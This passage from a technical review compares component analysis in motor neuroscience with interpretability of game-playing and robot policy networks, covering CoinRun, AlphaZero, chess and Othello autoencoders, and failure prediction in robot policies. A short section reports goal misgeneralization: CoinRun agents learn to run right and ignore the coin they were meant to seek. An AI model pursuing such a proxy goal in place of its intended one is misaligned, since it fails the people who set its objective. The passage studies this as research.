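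That conclusion requires the two surgeries to be equally difficult for someone without synergies, which they aren't in the four-muscle example. To push right with force 1 and as little effort as possible, the participant originally uses the activity $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$. After the compatible surgery, this must become $(0,0,0.5,0.5)$, which changes all four muscles, while after the incompatible one it must become $(0.5,0,0.5,0)$, which changes only two. If the compatible surgery had needed the smaller change, participants might have learned faster for that reason and not because of synergies. Berger and colleagues therefore calculated the average change that each surgery required and adjusted the compatible rotation until the two were similar.

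Even so, there may be differences that the synergies don't capture. Barradas and colleagues compared two incompatible surgeries that had the same effect on the extracted synergies. The "easy" one changed the individual muscles' forces as little as possible, and the "hard" one changed them as much as possible. If the 10% of muscle activity that the synergies left unexplained were just noise, both surgeries should have caused similar initial errors. But in 15 participants, the easy surgery caused much smaller ones. In further calculations, a difference remained even with eight synergies, which explained 98% of the variance on average.

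A small residual can matter this much because a mapping may amplify it. Suppose the participant activates muscles 1 and 2 at 0.55 and 0.45, and the synergy represents both as 0.5. The synergy misses only 1% of the squared activity. The difference produces a force of 0.1 under the mapping $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0.3 under $(3,-3,3,-3)$. The synergy alone predicts zero force under both mappings. *Modularity in motor control* summarizes a related argument by de Rugy and colleagues that researchers should judge synergies by the errors they introduce into the task.

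### The same test on neurons

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison with a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to recorded brain activity. Two monkeys controlled the cursor with 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex, each unit being the activity picked up by one electrode. Each day, the researchers used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that allows each unit its own noise, to find the ten-dimensional space that best described how the units varied together. They call this space the intrinsic manifold. The interface turned a point in the space into a cursor velocity.

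The researchers made within-manifold changes by shuffling the ten factors before the interface calculated the velocity. A monkey could then regain control by linking its usual patterns of activity to different movements. They made outside-manifold changes by shuffling the units before calculating the factors, so regaining control required units to vary together in new ways. The monkeys had up to 600 trials in a session to learn the new mapping.

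The monkeys regained good control in 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but their performance stayed poor in 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the original mapping returned, they briefly did worse after a within-manifold change but not after an outside-manifold one.

Sadtler and colleagues controlled for difficulty more thoroughly than the muscle studies did. The two kinds of change impaired performance equally at first, rotated the mapping by similar angles, and required similar changes in individual units' preferred directions. For one monkey, an outside-manifold change could shuffle about 39 units independently, so there were far more possible mappings to search through. For the other, the researchers shuffled units in ten fixed groups, so both kinds of change had 3,628,800 possible shuffles, and the difference in learning remained. A later study, described in Simons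 Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018), found that monkeys learn quickly by reusing existing patterns of activity.

Both experiments test the space that the components span more than the components themselves. In the four-muscle example, the patterns $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ span the same plane as the two synergies, so they predict the same difficulties, except where the predictions differ because muscle activity can't be negative.

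### Why learning is slow

Slow learning doesn't mean that the synergies are permanent. Borzelli, Gurgone and colleagues found in *Adaptation to Virtual Surgeries Across Multiple Practice Sessions* that after three daily sessions, people who practised an incompatible surgery did about as well as those who practised a compatible one. Well-practised habits might delay learning just as fixed wiring would.

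Real surgery gives some evidence that the groups can last. *Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization* followed two monkeys after a tendon transfer. The monkeys' main finger synergies stayed stable, while the timing and strength of activation changed. Moving a tendon changes the mechanics of the limb, so groups that came only from those mechanics should have changed.

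Dal'Bello and colleagues built a computer model of the learner, with ten muscles and five synergies, that shows another possible cause of the delay. The model learns by gradient descent, using its own estimate of what each muscle does to correct errors. It never overcame the incompatible surgery when only the strengths of the synergies could change. When the synergies themselves could change too, it improved, but more slowly than after a compatible surgery, as people do. It learned both equally fast once the researchers gave it the true new mapping instead of its estimate. The model's delay therefore came from having to discover what the muscles now did, which is difficult because the old synergies rarely produce the muscle patterns that would reveal it.

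The model also fails to reproduce the finding that people learn a simple change in the cursor's force more easily than a compatible surgery, although neither should require new synergies. In the model, a compatible surgery was no harder to learn than a rotation of the force. Dal'Bello and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the surgeries used on people were based on estimated synergies, which left out muscle activity that mattered for the task.

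### A learning-speed test for policy networks

Using this test to check features in a policy network is a proposal that no published work seems to have tried. The closest studies simulate brains. For example, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* models how a recurrent network might recover from outside-manifold changes.

Let $x$ be the activity of a policy's last hidden layer and $V$ the weights that turn it into action scores, $y=Vx$. The experimenter replaces $V$ with $VT$, retrains the network briefly, and measures how quickly its performance recovers. In the compatible version, $T$ lets the network produce every output by recombining the proposed features. In the incompatible version, at least one output depends on a direction that those features don't span. The new output weights must stay frozen, or the network could learn to undo $T$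 without changing its features. Swapping a game's buttons wouldn't create an incompatible version, because it only reorders the action scores, which the old features can still produce.

A sparse autoencoder's latents together usually span the whole layer, so no change is incompatible with the full dictionary. The experimenter would have to test a smaller set, such as the 20 latents whose ablation or steering most affects the agent's actions.

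A more serious problem is that gradient training can alter every weight. Suppose the hidden layer is linear, $x=Bz$, where $z$ is the activity of the layer below and the columns of $B$ play the part of synergies. For an output error $\delta$ on one input, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $B$ changes the output by

$$\Delta y=-\eta\,VTT^{\top}V^{\top}\delta\,\lVert z\rVert^2=-\eta\,VV^{\top}\delta\,\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

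The rotation cancels because $TT^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. If the initial errors are equal, training $B$ corrects for compatible and incompatible changes at exactly the same speed. The gradient acts like the true mapping in Dal'Bello and colleagues' model, because it reflects how every unit now affects the output. A network could therefore depend heavily on a set of features and still show no delay in learning incompatible changes. With a nonlinear layer the cancellation is only approximate, but the problem remains.

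Freezing $B$ and training only the earlier layers would make the test more sensitive. The correction they receive is $B^{\top}T^{\top}V^{\top}\delta$, which is zero for any output that depends only on directions outside the columns of $B$. But if $B$ strongly amplifies some directions, the network will learn changes along them faster whether or not they are meaningful features. A difference in learning speed would need several controls before it said much about the features:

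- **Equal-sized changes.** Compatible and incompatible rotations should turn the output weights through the same angle, lower the score equally at first, and require equally large changes in activity.
- **Random directions.** The experimenter should repeat the test with random sets of directions that span equally many dimensions and carry as much of the layer's variance. Principal components are a stricter comparison, because they carry the most variance without having to be features.
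- **Repeated runs.** Each comparison needs many rotations and training seeds, since one rotation may be unusually easy.
- **A known bottleneck.** The experimenter can build a policy in which only five units feed a much larger hidden layer, so that the space available to its activity is known. If the test finds no delay for changes outside that space, a similar result in an ordinary policy is no evidence against its features.

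## Game-playing networks, where the true game state is known

A game's software records where every wall, enemy and chess piece is, so researchers can compare a policy network's components with the true state of the game. They can also edit the network and count how often it then loses.

### Finding objects in CoinRun

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues became the first to apply NMF to a policy network, using an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The player must dodge buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the far end of each level. The game generates its levels at random, which makes them hard to memorize. The network takes one 64 × 64 image at a time as input and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each action and a value, which estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

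The researchers chose the third of five convolutional layers because they found the others much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each a map of where one filter responds in the frame. They sampled a few thousand frames and made every position in every frame a row of the data matrix, with the channels as columns (the transpose of the layout used so far). With maps of 32 by 32 positions, 3,000 frames would give about three million rows. NMF does not use the position a row came from, so it treats a coin the same way wherever it appears. Each component is a direction in the 32-channel space, with a map of its strength in every frame.

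The researchers extracted 16 directions and labelled each by hand after looking at the patches where it was strongest. The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left edge of box". Three labels mentioned the left end of a platform and two mentioned buzzsaws. The directions with similar labels could be split components, or they could respond to differences that the labels don't describe.

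Looking only at the strongest patches can also miss that a direction responds to more than one feature. When the researchers searched for the strongest frame at each position separately, they found that the coin direction also responded to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the picture, so a rule that limited each component to one region, like the patches in calcium imaging, could separate the two responses.

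Most directions had nearly all their weight on a single channel, so NMF was mostly picking out channels instead of unmixing them. This is only weak evidence that single channels are the network's own units, because NMF can always reproduce the data exactly by assigning one component to each channel, if it has enough components.

NMF worked better on attributions, which estimate how much each activation contributes to the value. If later layers compute the value $F(a)$ from the activations $a$, the attributions are

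$$a\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They add up to $F(a)-F(0)$. Some are negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. The resulting components picked out objects that mattered to the value, but their signs were sometimes surprising. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

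### Training on fewer levels

Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of levels, with two networks for each set size. Two researchers rated eight features from each network on whether each feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its attributions made sense.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
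| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings are averages over both networks and both raters, who sometimes disagreed widely: for one network trained on 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Nobody told the raters how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly its value estimate rose during a level. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear.

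The rating criteria may also have contributed to the trend. A network that has memorized 100 levels may use a background object to work out how far it has got. The raters expected background objects to be irrelevant, so they could rate a component lower for correctly showing what the network used. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse training produces interpretable features "highly unproven".

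### Blinding the agent

To test whether the network used its components, the researchers removed one direction $v$ from what the next layer receives. They multiplied that layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which deletes the part of the activations along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

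| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and hardly changed the others, so the network uses this component to avoid buzzsaws. Removing the enemy direction left buzzsaw failures at 0.36%, so the two edits also serve as controls for each other. Removing the enemy direction also raised failures from right-moving enemies, but enemies can turn around. This is better evidence of a specific role than the lesions that stopped only Donkey Kong, because the label predicted which kind of failure would increase and all the failures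 came from the same game.

The agent in the last row, which can't see buzzsaws at all, fails on 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced about 39% of the possible increase in the failure rate. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% before it damaged other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. It has no connections that skip layers, so the remaining information has to pass through other directions in the same layer. The direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is one candidate.

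### The coin that the agent ignores

Finding a coin component in an agent doesn't establish that the agent pursues the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents with the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that such an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of these coins while running to the end of the level.

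During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate value had learned different substitutes for the coin. Across 950 images, the estimated value rose near the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimated value peaked just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

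This limits what value attributions can show, because they describe the value estimate and not the choice of action. Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps highlighted the coin as well as the wall, even though the coin hardly affected the value. Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how the agent died after their edits. In their network, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one step when a curved yellow-brown shape that looked like a coin appeared next to a wall. But they didn't report removing the coin direction. An agent that runs right might succeed without it on ordinary levels, so removing it would be a useful test on levels with the coin in an unusual place.

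More varied training can separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins at varying positions in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

### AlphaZero's factors

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 channels for each of the 64 squares. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) flattened these outputs the same way as in CoinRun, so 10,000 positions gave 640,000 rows per block. The paper extracted 36 factors from each block, or 720 in all.

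Some factors tracked possible diagonal moves by the player or the opponent. In the first block, these moves were at most three squares long, and longer ones appeared only in later blocks. This fits the architecture, because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, but a random network would have the same limit. A factor in the third block seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

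McGrath and colleagues checked these interpretations by displaying the factors on 50 randomly chosen positions, and report that they held in most of them. This is a weak test, since an exact one would be easy. The rules of chess determine how many enemy pieces can reach each square, so a program could compare the third-block factor with the true count in all 640,000 rows. McGrath and colleagues agree that an interpretation needs quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input. They left most factors in the later blocks unexplained and suggest three possible reasons: the wrong number of factors, activations that no longer correspond to their squares, or concepts too complex to recognize without tracing earlier layers.

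### Scoring latents against the board

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) makes exact comparisons using two small transformers that predict the next move from a written list of moves. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Neither network receives the board as input, but earlier work had shown that simple probes can read the position from their activations.

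The researchers trained over 500 sparse autoencoders for each game and scored them on facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. Coverage is the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each fact, averaged over all facts. For board reconstruction, the researchers used one set of games to find latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. On new games, they predicted that the fact was true whenever any of those latents was active.

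| Activations and method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random network, autoencoder | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network, autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Trained network, linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that almost all the information is present, and the autoencoders recover most of it. But coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because many latents represent only part of a fact. For example, if five latents each respond only to a knight on f3, and each does so in a different fifth of the positions that have one, then each has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, but together they have an F1 of 1. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces also lowers coverage, because it has high precision for each piece but misses the positions where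 that piece is part of a different arrangement.

Coverage should be compared with a baseline, such as a latent that is always active. An average Othello position has about 34 discs, so each of the 128 facts is true about 27% of the time, and the always-active latent would have an average F1 of roughly 0.4. The trained network's 0.52 is therefore not very impressive. In chess, the pieces are spread over so many possible facts that the same baseline would score below 0.1, which makes a coverage of 0.48 much more impressive.

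Board reconstruction clearly distinguishes the trained network from the random control, whereas automatic descriptions of latents had barely distinguished trained transformers from random ones. Autoencoders with 8,192 latents also scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by the usual measures. The wider autoencoders did, however, have more chances to contain a matching latent.

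These tests can find only facts that the researchers thought to list, so they miss latents that represent unlisted strategic ideas. They also don't show whether the network uses its latents to choose a move.

### From playing agents to simpler models and small games

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses concepts to train a simpler model to imitate a policy, a process called distillation. A good imitation shows that the concepts carry enough information to choose the same actions, but the original policy may use something else. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a model with a "coin" concept and one with an "end wall" concept could imitate the agent equally well, because the two objects always appear together. Moving the coin away from the wall would show which model still matches the agent.

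A component's effect on the action scores is easy to calculate in an agent's last hidden layer. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained an autoencoder on this layer of a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. A latent with strength $z$ and direction $d$ adds $zVd$ to the action scores, where $V$ is the output weights. One latent was active on about 1% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze. It raised the scores for continuing left or turning up relative to going back. This effect fits the latent's label, but DuPlessie chose this latent as an example after inspecting latents by hand.

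About 80% of the 2,048 latents never activated in 1,000 games. The remaining 410 or so are fewer than the layer's 512 units, so this autoencoder is very unlikely to have separated more features than the layer has dimensions. With 50 latents active at a time, the average live latent was active on about 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers latents that are active on more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

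Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a game whose rule is hidden from the agent but known to the experimenter. The agent must put shapes into four buckets, and in each episode one of two rules determines the correct bucket for each shape. The agent can find out which rule applies only by trying a move. It usually tried one rule first and switched to the other if the game rejected the move.

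For each shape and bucket, the researchers grouped all latents with a precision of at least 0.8 and checked whether any latent in the group was active when the agent chose that shape or bucket. Average recall was 1.00 for buckets and 0.79 for shapes, but the groups' precision was only 0.51 for buckets and 0.72 for shapes. A group of precise latents can be imprecise if they are active on the same correct decisions but on different wrong ones. For example, if five latents are all active on the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also active on 20 different wrong ones, each latent has a precision of 0.8 but the group has a precision of only 0.44.

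The autoencoder's training also contributed to the bucket result. Tan and colleagues rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the agent's action scores, which directly encouraged it to represent the chosen bucket. They don't report a version without this reward, which would show how much of the match came from the agent's own representation.

The scale of an autoencoder's inputs can matter as much as its training objective. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, note that a network's output weights amplify some directions more than others. If one direction is amplified by 100 and another by 1, errors that were equal before the scaling are weighted 10,000 to 1 when an autoencoder is trained on the output scores. In synthetic tests where the true factors were sparse before the scaling, removing the scaling raised the average cosine with those factors from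 0.50 to 0.84. When the factors were sparse after the scaling, removing it lowered the average cosine from 0.84 to 0.48. Nobody knows which case applies to a real policy, so a researcher should check whether the same components appear when the scale changes.

Researchers studying stronger chess networks have also become more careful about choosing examples. *Chessformer* (2026) trains a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input, on the chess network MAIA-3. It shows the first 20 features from each layer instead of the most attractive ones. The order is arbitrary, so these features are close to a random sample, and readers can use them to judge how many features make sense. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a more demanding outside check, in which Schut and colleagues found concepts in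 AlphaZero that people could learn.

### Missing checks

Most of these studies used only some of the checks that are common in neuroscience.

| Network | Comparison with the game | Number of components | Random network | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | By eye | Chosen by hand | No | Edited weights |
| AlphaZero | By eye, 50 positions | 36 in every block | No | No |
| Chess and Othello | Scored on every square | Two sizes compared | Yes | No |
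| Ms. Pac-Man | By eye | 2,048 latents | No | Effect on action scores calculated |
| Hidden rules | Scored on 10,000 decisions | One autoencoder analysed | No | No |

A random network would be an especially useful control for CoinRun. Even untrained filters respond to edges, so the patches that activate them most strongly might also look like the left ends of platforms. The raters could label components from trained and random networks without knowing which was which. For AlphaZero, repeating the factorization with 18 and 72 factors would show whether the unexplained factors were blends that separate when more factors are used.

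None of the five studies reports how often the same components return when the researchers repeat the analysis. A factorization with only 32 or 256 channels is small enough to run many times on one frozen policy, but retraining the policy can change how it plays. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two versions answered the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, with one standard defence about 90% of the time, and the other two chose a different one almost as often. A component that appears in only one of those networks might reflect a real difference between them.

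## Sparse autoencoders in robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots. OpenVLA is a single language model that outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs a sequence of future movements as continuous numbers. Most of the studies below test these two policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

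A researcher can name a latent in a language model by reading the passages that activate it or checking which words it makes more likely. A robot policy outputs a list of numbers, and a small change in one of them may mean nothing or may be the start of a missed grasp. The researcher can find out which only by letting the robot continue. Each error also changes what the camera records next, so small errors can grow. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues write in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings about language models don't simply transfer to these policies, partly because the policies have mixed inputs and outputs.

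### Running the robot on reconstructions

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, first tested whether their autoencoders kept what the policy needs. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction at every step and let the robot act on the result. These are some of the layers they tested:

| Layer | Explained variance | Live latents | Success, original | Success, reconstruction |
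|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, 0 | 0.911 | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 16 | 0.999 | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 24 | 0.998 | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, 31 (last) | 0.995 | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 0.963 | 100% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 0.997 | 14.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 (last) | 0.959 | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The autoencoder at layer 16 of OpenVLA explains 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never succeeds. π0.5 keeps a success rate of at least 95% at all eight layers tested, including some where the autoencoder explains much less of the variance.

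Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies output actions. A small error in an early layer of OpenVLA can change a token to another of its 256 possible values, and the effects accumulate. An episode of 220 steps has 1,540 tokens, so even if only one in 1,000 were badly wrong, we would expect one or two such errors per episode. The failed robots typically stalled. Once the policy output movements close to zero, the camera image stopped changing, so the policy had no new input to make it move again. In π0.5, a small error shifts a continuous movement slightly. The last layer of OpenVLA does best because there are few later layers to amplify the error.

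This account is plausible, but the autoencoder may also have left out something important. If one direction carries 99.9% of a layer's variance, an autoencoder can score 0.999 by reconstructing only that direction. Only about 1,000 latents were live at layer 16, which has 4,096 dimensions. But layer 5 of the action expert had only about 150 live latents for 1,024 dimensions, and π0.5 still worked. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenVLA still succeeded with the noise, the autoencoder must have lost something specific.

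Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also found that substitution reduced OpenVLA's success to zero at every layer except the last. But π0.5 failed too when they averaged its action expert's tokens, one for each of 50 future movements, before applying the autoencoder. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although explained variance stayed above 0.95. A policy with continuous outputs can therefore still fail when it loses information it needs.

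Like explained variance, substitution tests a whole dictionary at once, so π0.5's good results don't validate any particular latent.

### Events from the arm's movement

Jin and colleagues wanted to find latents that matter for behaviour without first looking at the latents. For each rollout, they found the smallest set of points that, joined by straight lines, stayed within a fixed distance of the path of the robot's gripper. This gave about four to seven keyframes per rollout, usually at moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar keyframes within each task by camera image, gripper state and progress through the episode, and kept groups that occurred in at least half of the task's rollouts. This method can miss events that don't alter the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

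They then scored each latent by the shape of its activity from five steps before a keyframe to five steps after. The three templates are a pulse, a step up and a step down. If $\bar z_t$ is the latent's activity at step $t$ and $\tilde q$ is a template shifted to have mean zero and scaled to length 1, the score is

$$s=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}\tilde q(\delta)\,\bar z_{t+\delta}\Bigr).$$

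A latent that jumps from 0 to 1 at the keyframe scores 1.65 on the "step up" template, as does one that jumps from 10 to 11. A latent that stays at 10 scores zero.

Neuroscientists do something similar when they align a neuron's spikes to each repetition of a stimulus or movement, average over the repetitions, and compare the result with the firing rate before the event. Jin and colleagues instead pick the best-fitting template in each rollout before averaging over rollouts. A latent that steps up in half of the rollouts and down in the other half therefore scores as well as one that always steps up, whereas the neuroscientists' average for it would be flat.

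Noise doesn't cancel out either. If a latent's activity is random with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each rollout has one keyframe of a given kind, the latent's average score is at least $0.8\sigma$. A noisy latent can therefore outrank a weaker one that reliably follows the event. Rescoring the latents around shifted keyframes would show how much of each score comes from noise, or from the kind of slow drift that produces nonsense correlations.

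### Switching off one latent at a time

The scores only nominate candidates. To test them, Jin and colleagues removed one latent $i$ from the activations $h$ throughout a rollout:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is its strength, $d_i$ its direction, and $\alpha=0$ switches it off. This leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, so the failures caused by substitution can't confuse the result. They compared the event score with two simpler ones, the latent's mean activity near events and its mean activity over the whole task, and with randomly chosen live latents. The table gives success rates averaged over the top three latents for π0.5 and the top five for OpenVLA.

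| Layer | No edit | Event shape | Mean near events | Mean over task | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event score found latents that matter more than those found by the other methods. In the action expert, choosing the most active latents worked at least as well. Switching off 16 random latents together at layer 0 of the backbone reduced success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8%, so the backbone's results don't show that its latents are unused.

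The random latents were usually less active than the selected ones, so removing them changed the activations less. Jin and colleagues therefore also tested edits of equal size. In the last layer of the action expert, weakening the selected latent to 60% of its strength reduced success from 99% to 77%. An equally large edit along a principal component reduced it to 79.5%, along an independent component to 84%, and along a random direction to 89%. The autoencoder's direction therefore mattered only slightly more than the one from PCA. In OpenVLA, no edit of this size had a clear effect, so the 19-point drop from switching latents off entirely still lacks a control of equal size.

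The effects were also not specific to one task. When Jin and colleagues switched off OpenVLA latents selected for an event in one task, success fell by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on another. The CoinRun edits were much more selective, since removing the buzzsaw direction increased only buzzsaw failures. Part of the drop in π0.5's success came from editing every step. On 12 tasks, success was 17% when the latent was off for the whole rollout but 71% when it was off for only 30 steps near the end.

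Switching off the top three latents in the action expert's last layer reduced success by 69 points in the original test and by 67 to 89 points in repeats with new starting positions and two retrained autoencoders. But at most two of the top five latents matched between autoencoders.

Success rates don't reflect changes in how the robot does a task, so Jin and colleagues also measured how high it lifted a bowl. They tried six latents on each of two tasks. On each task, amplifying one of the six by 50% made the robot lift the bowl 6 to 7 cm higher without causing failures. One of these two latents came from the random group. In a later experiment, they amplified a different latent, from another autoencoder, on 30 unused starting positions, and the robot lifted the bowl only 0.9 cm higher. The experiments aren't directly comparable, but we should expect the best of several candidates to look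 better than it is.

### Selecting and testing on the same episodes

In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about circular analysis, or double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select a component and to test it. Suppose we record 500 rollouts, half of them successful, and look for latents that predict the outcome. For each of 2,048 latents, we take the 30 rollouts in which it was most active and count the successes. If all the latents are noise, a typical one will have 15 successes, but the highest count among the 2,048 will be about 24 and the lowest about 6. Someone who tested the highest one on the same rollouts, as if it were the only candidate, would get a p-value of about 0.001. In new rollouts, about half of the 30 in which it was most active would be successes.

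The remedy is to select latents on some episodes and test them on others. As with resampling, each episode has to be kept whole, so no episode contributes data to both sets. A claim that a latent works on new tasks has to be tested on tasks that weren't used to select it. Jin and colleagues mostly avoid the problem in their interventions because they ranked latents by activity and then measured success in new rollouts.

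### Predicting failure

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used almost the same selection as in this example, with 500 OpenVLA rollouts and 2,048 latents. Only one of the 30 rollouts in which latent 480 was most active succeeded, compared with 28 of the 30 for latent 1578. Noise would be very unlikely to produce such extremes, but differences between tasks might. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy. For three of the four latents most associated with failure, all 30 rollouts came from the moka pot task. A latent that responded to this task rather than to failure would average 3.6 successes in 30 rollouts, and would have one or none about 3% of the time. Latent 480 is harder to explain this way because its 30 rollouts came from four tasks.

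Rogers and colleagues held out clips for a describe-and-predict test of their latents. The average AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. This result supports the descriptions as a group, but it doesn't show whether the latents predict failure.

They also trained a classifier on all the latents to predict failure and tested it on 95 held-out rollouts. A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover, so they restored saved simulator states and ran the policy four more times from each. The point of no return is the first tested moment after which all these runs fail. This estimate is rough because four runs from a state with a 25% chance of recovery will all fail about a third of the time.

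Before this point, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 using latents and 0.65 using the original activations, with overlapping confidence intervals. With one alarm threshold, it caught 55% of failures in time, typically 160 steps ahead, and gave false alarms on 25% of successful rollouts. But going by the published success rates, a predictor that knew only the task would have an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. The paper's baseline always predicts the more common outcome at each step, so it doesn't rule out that the classifier is only recognizing the task. Measuring the AUROC within each task would show whether the latents help predict which attempts at that task will fail.

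Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, held out more of their data. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "gripper closing next" and "bowl grasped", and named a latent only if a concept was true almost every time it fired. They then kept the name only if its precision was at least 0.9 on other episodes. For OpenVLA, these episodes included new starting positions and a task they hadn't used before. Some names passed this test, whereas single units, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced none that did.

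A monitor using the named latents detected π0.5's failures in simulation with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations. Failed episodes last longer, but an alarm based only on duration came much later than the monitor's. On a physical robot, the main monitor scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, and both confidence intervals included chance. Explaining failures was harder than detecting them. A language model diagnosing failures from the named latents identified the right type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

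Ahmed and colleagues also forced named latents to stay strongly active. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, while random directions had little effect. In π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Forcing a latent named for movement along +x to stay active reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The latent's name predicted the robot's movements on held-out episodes, but not the effect of forcing the latent to stay active.

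### General and memorized latents

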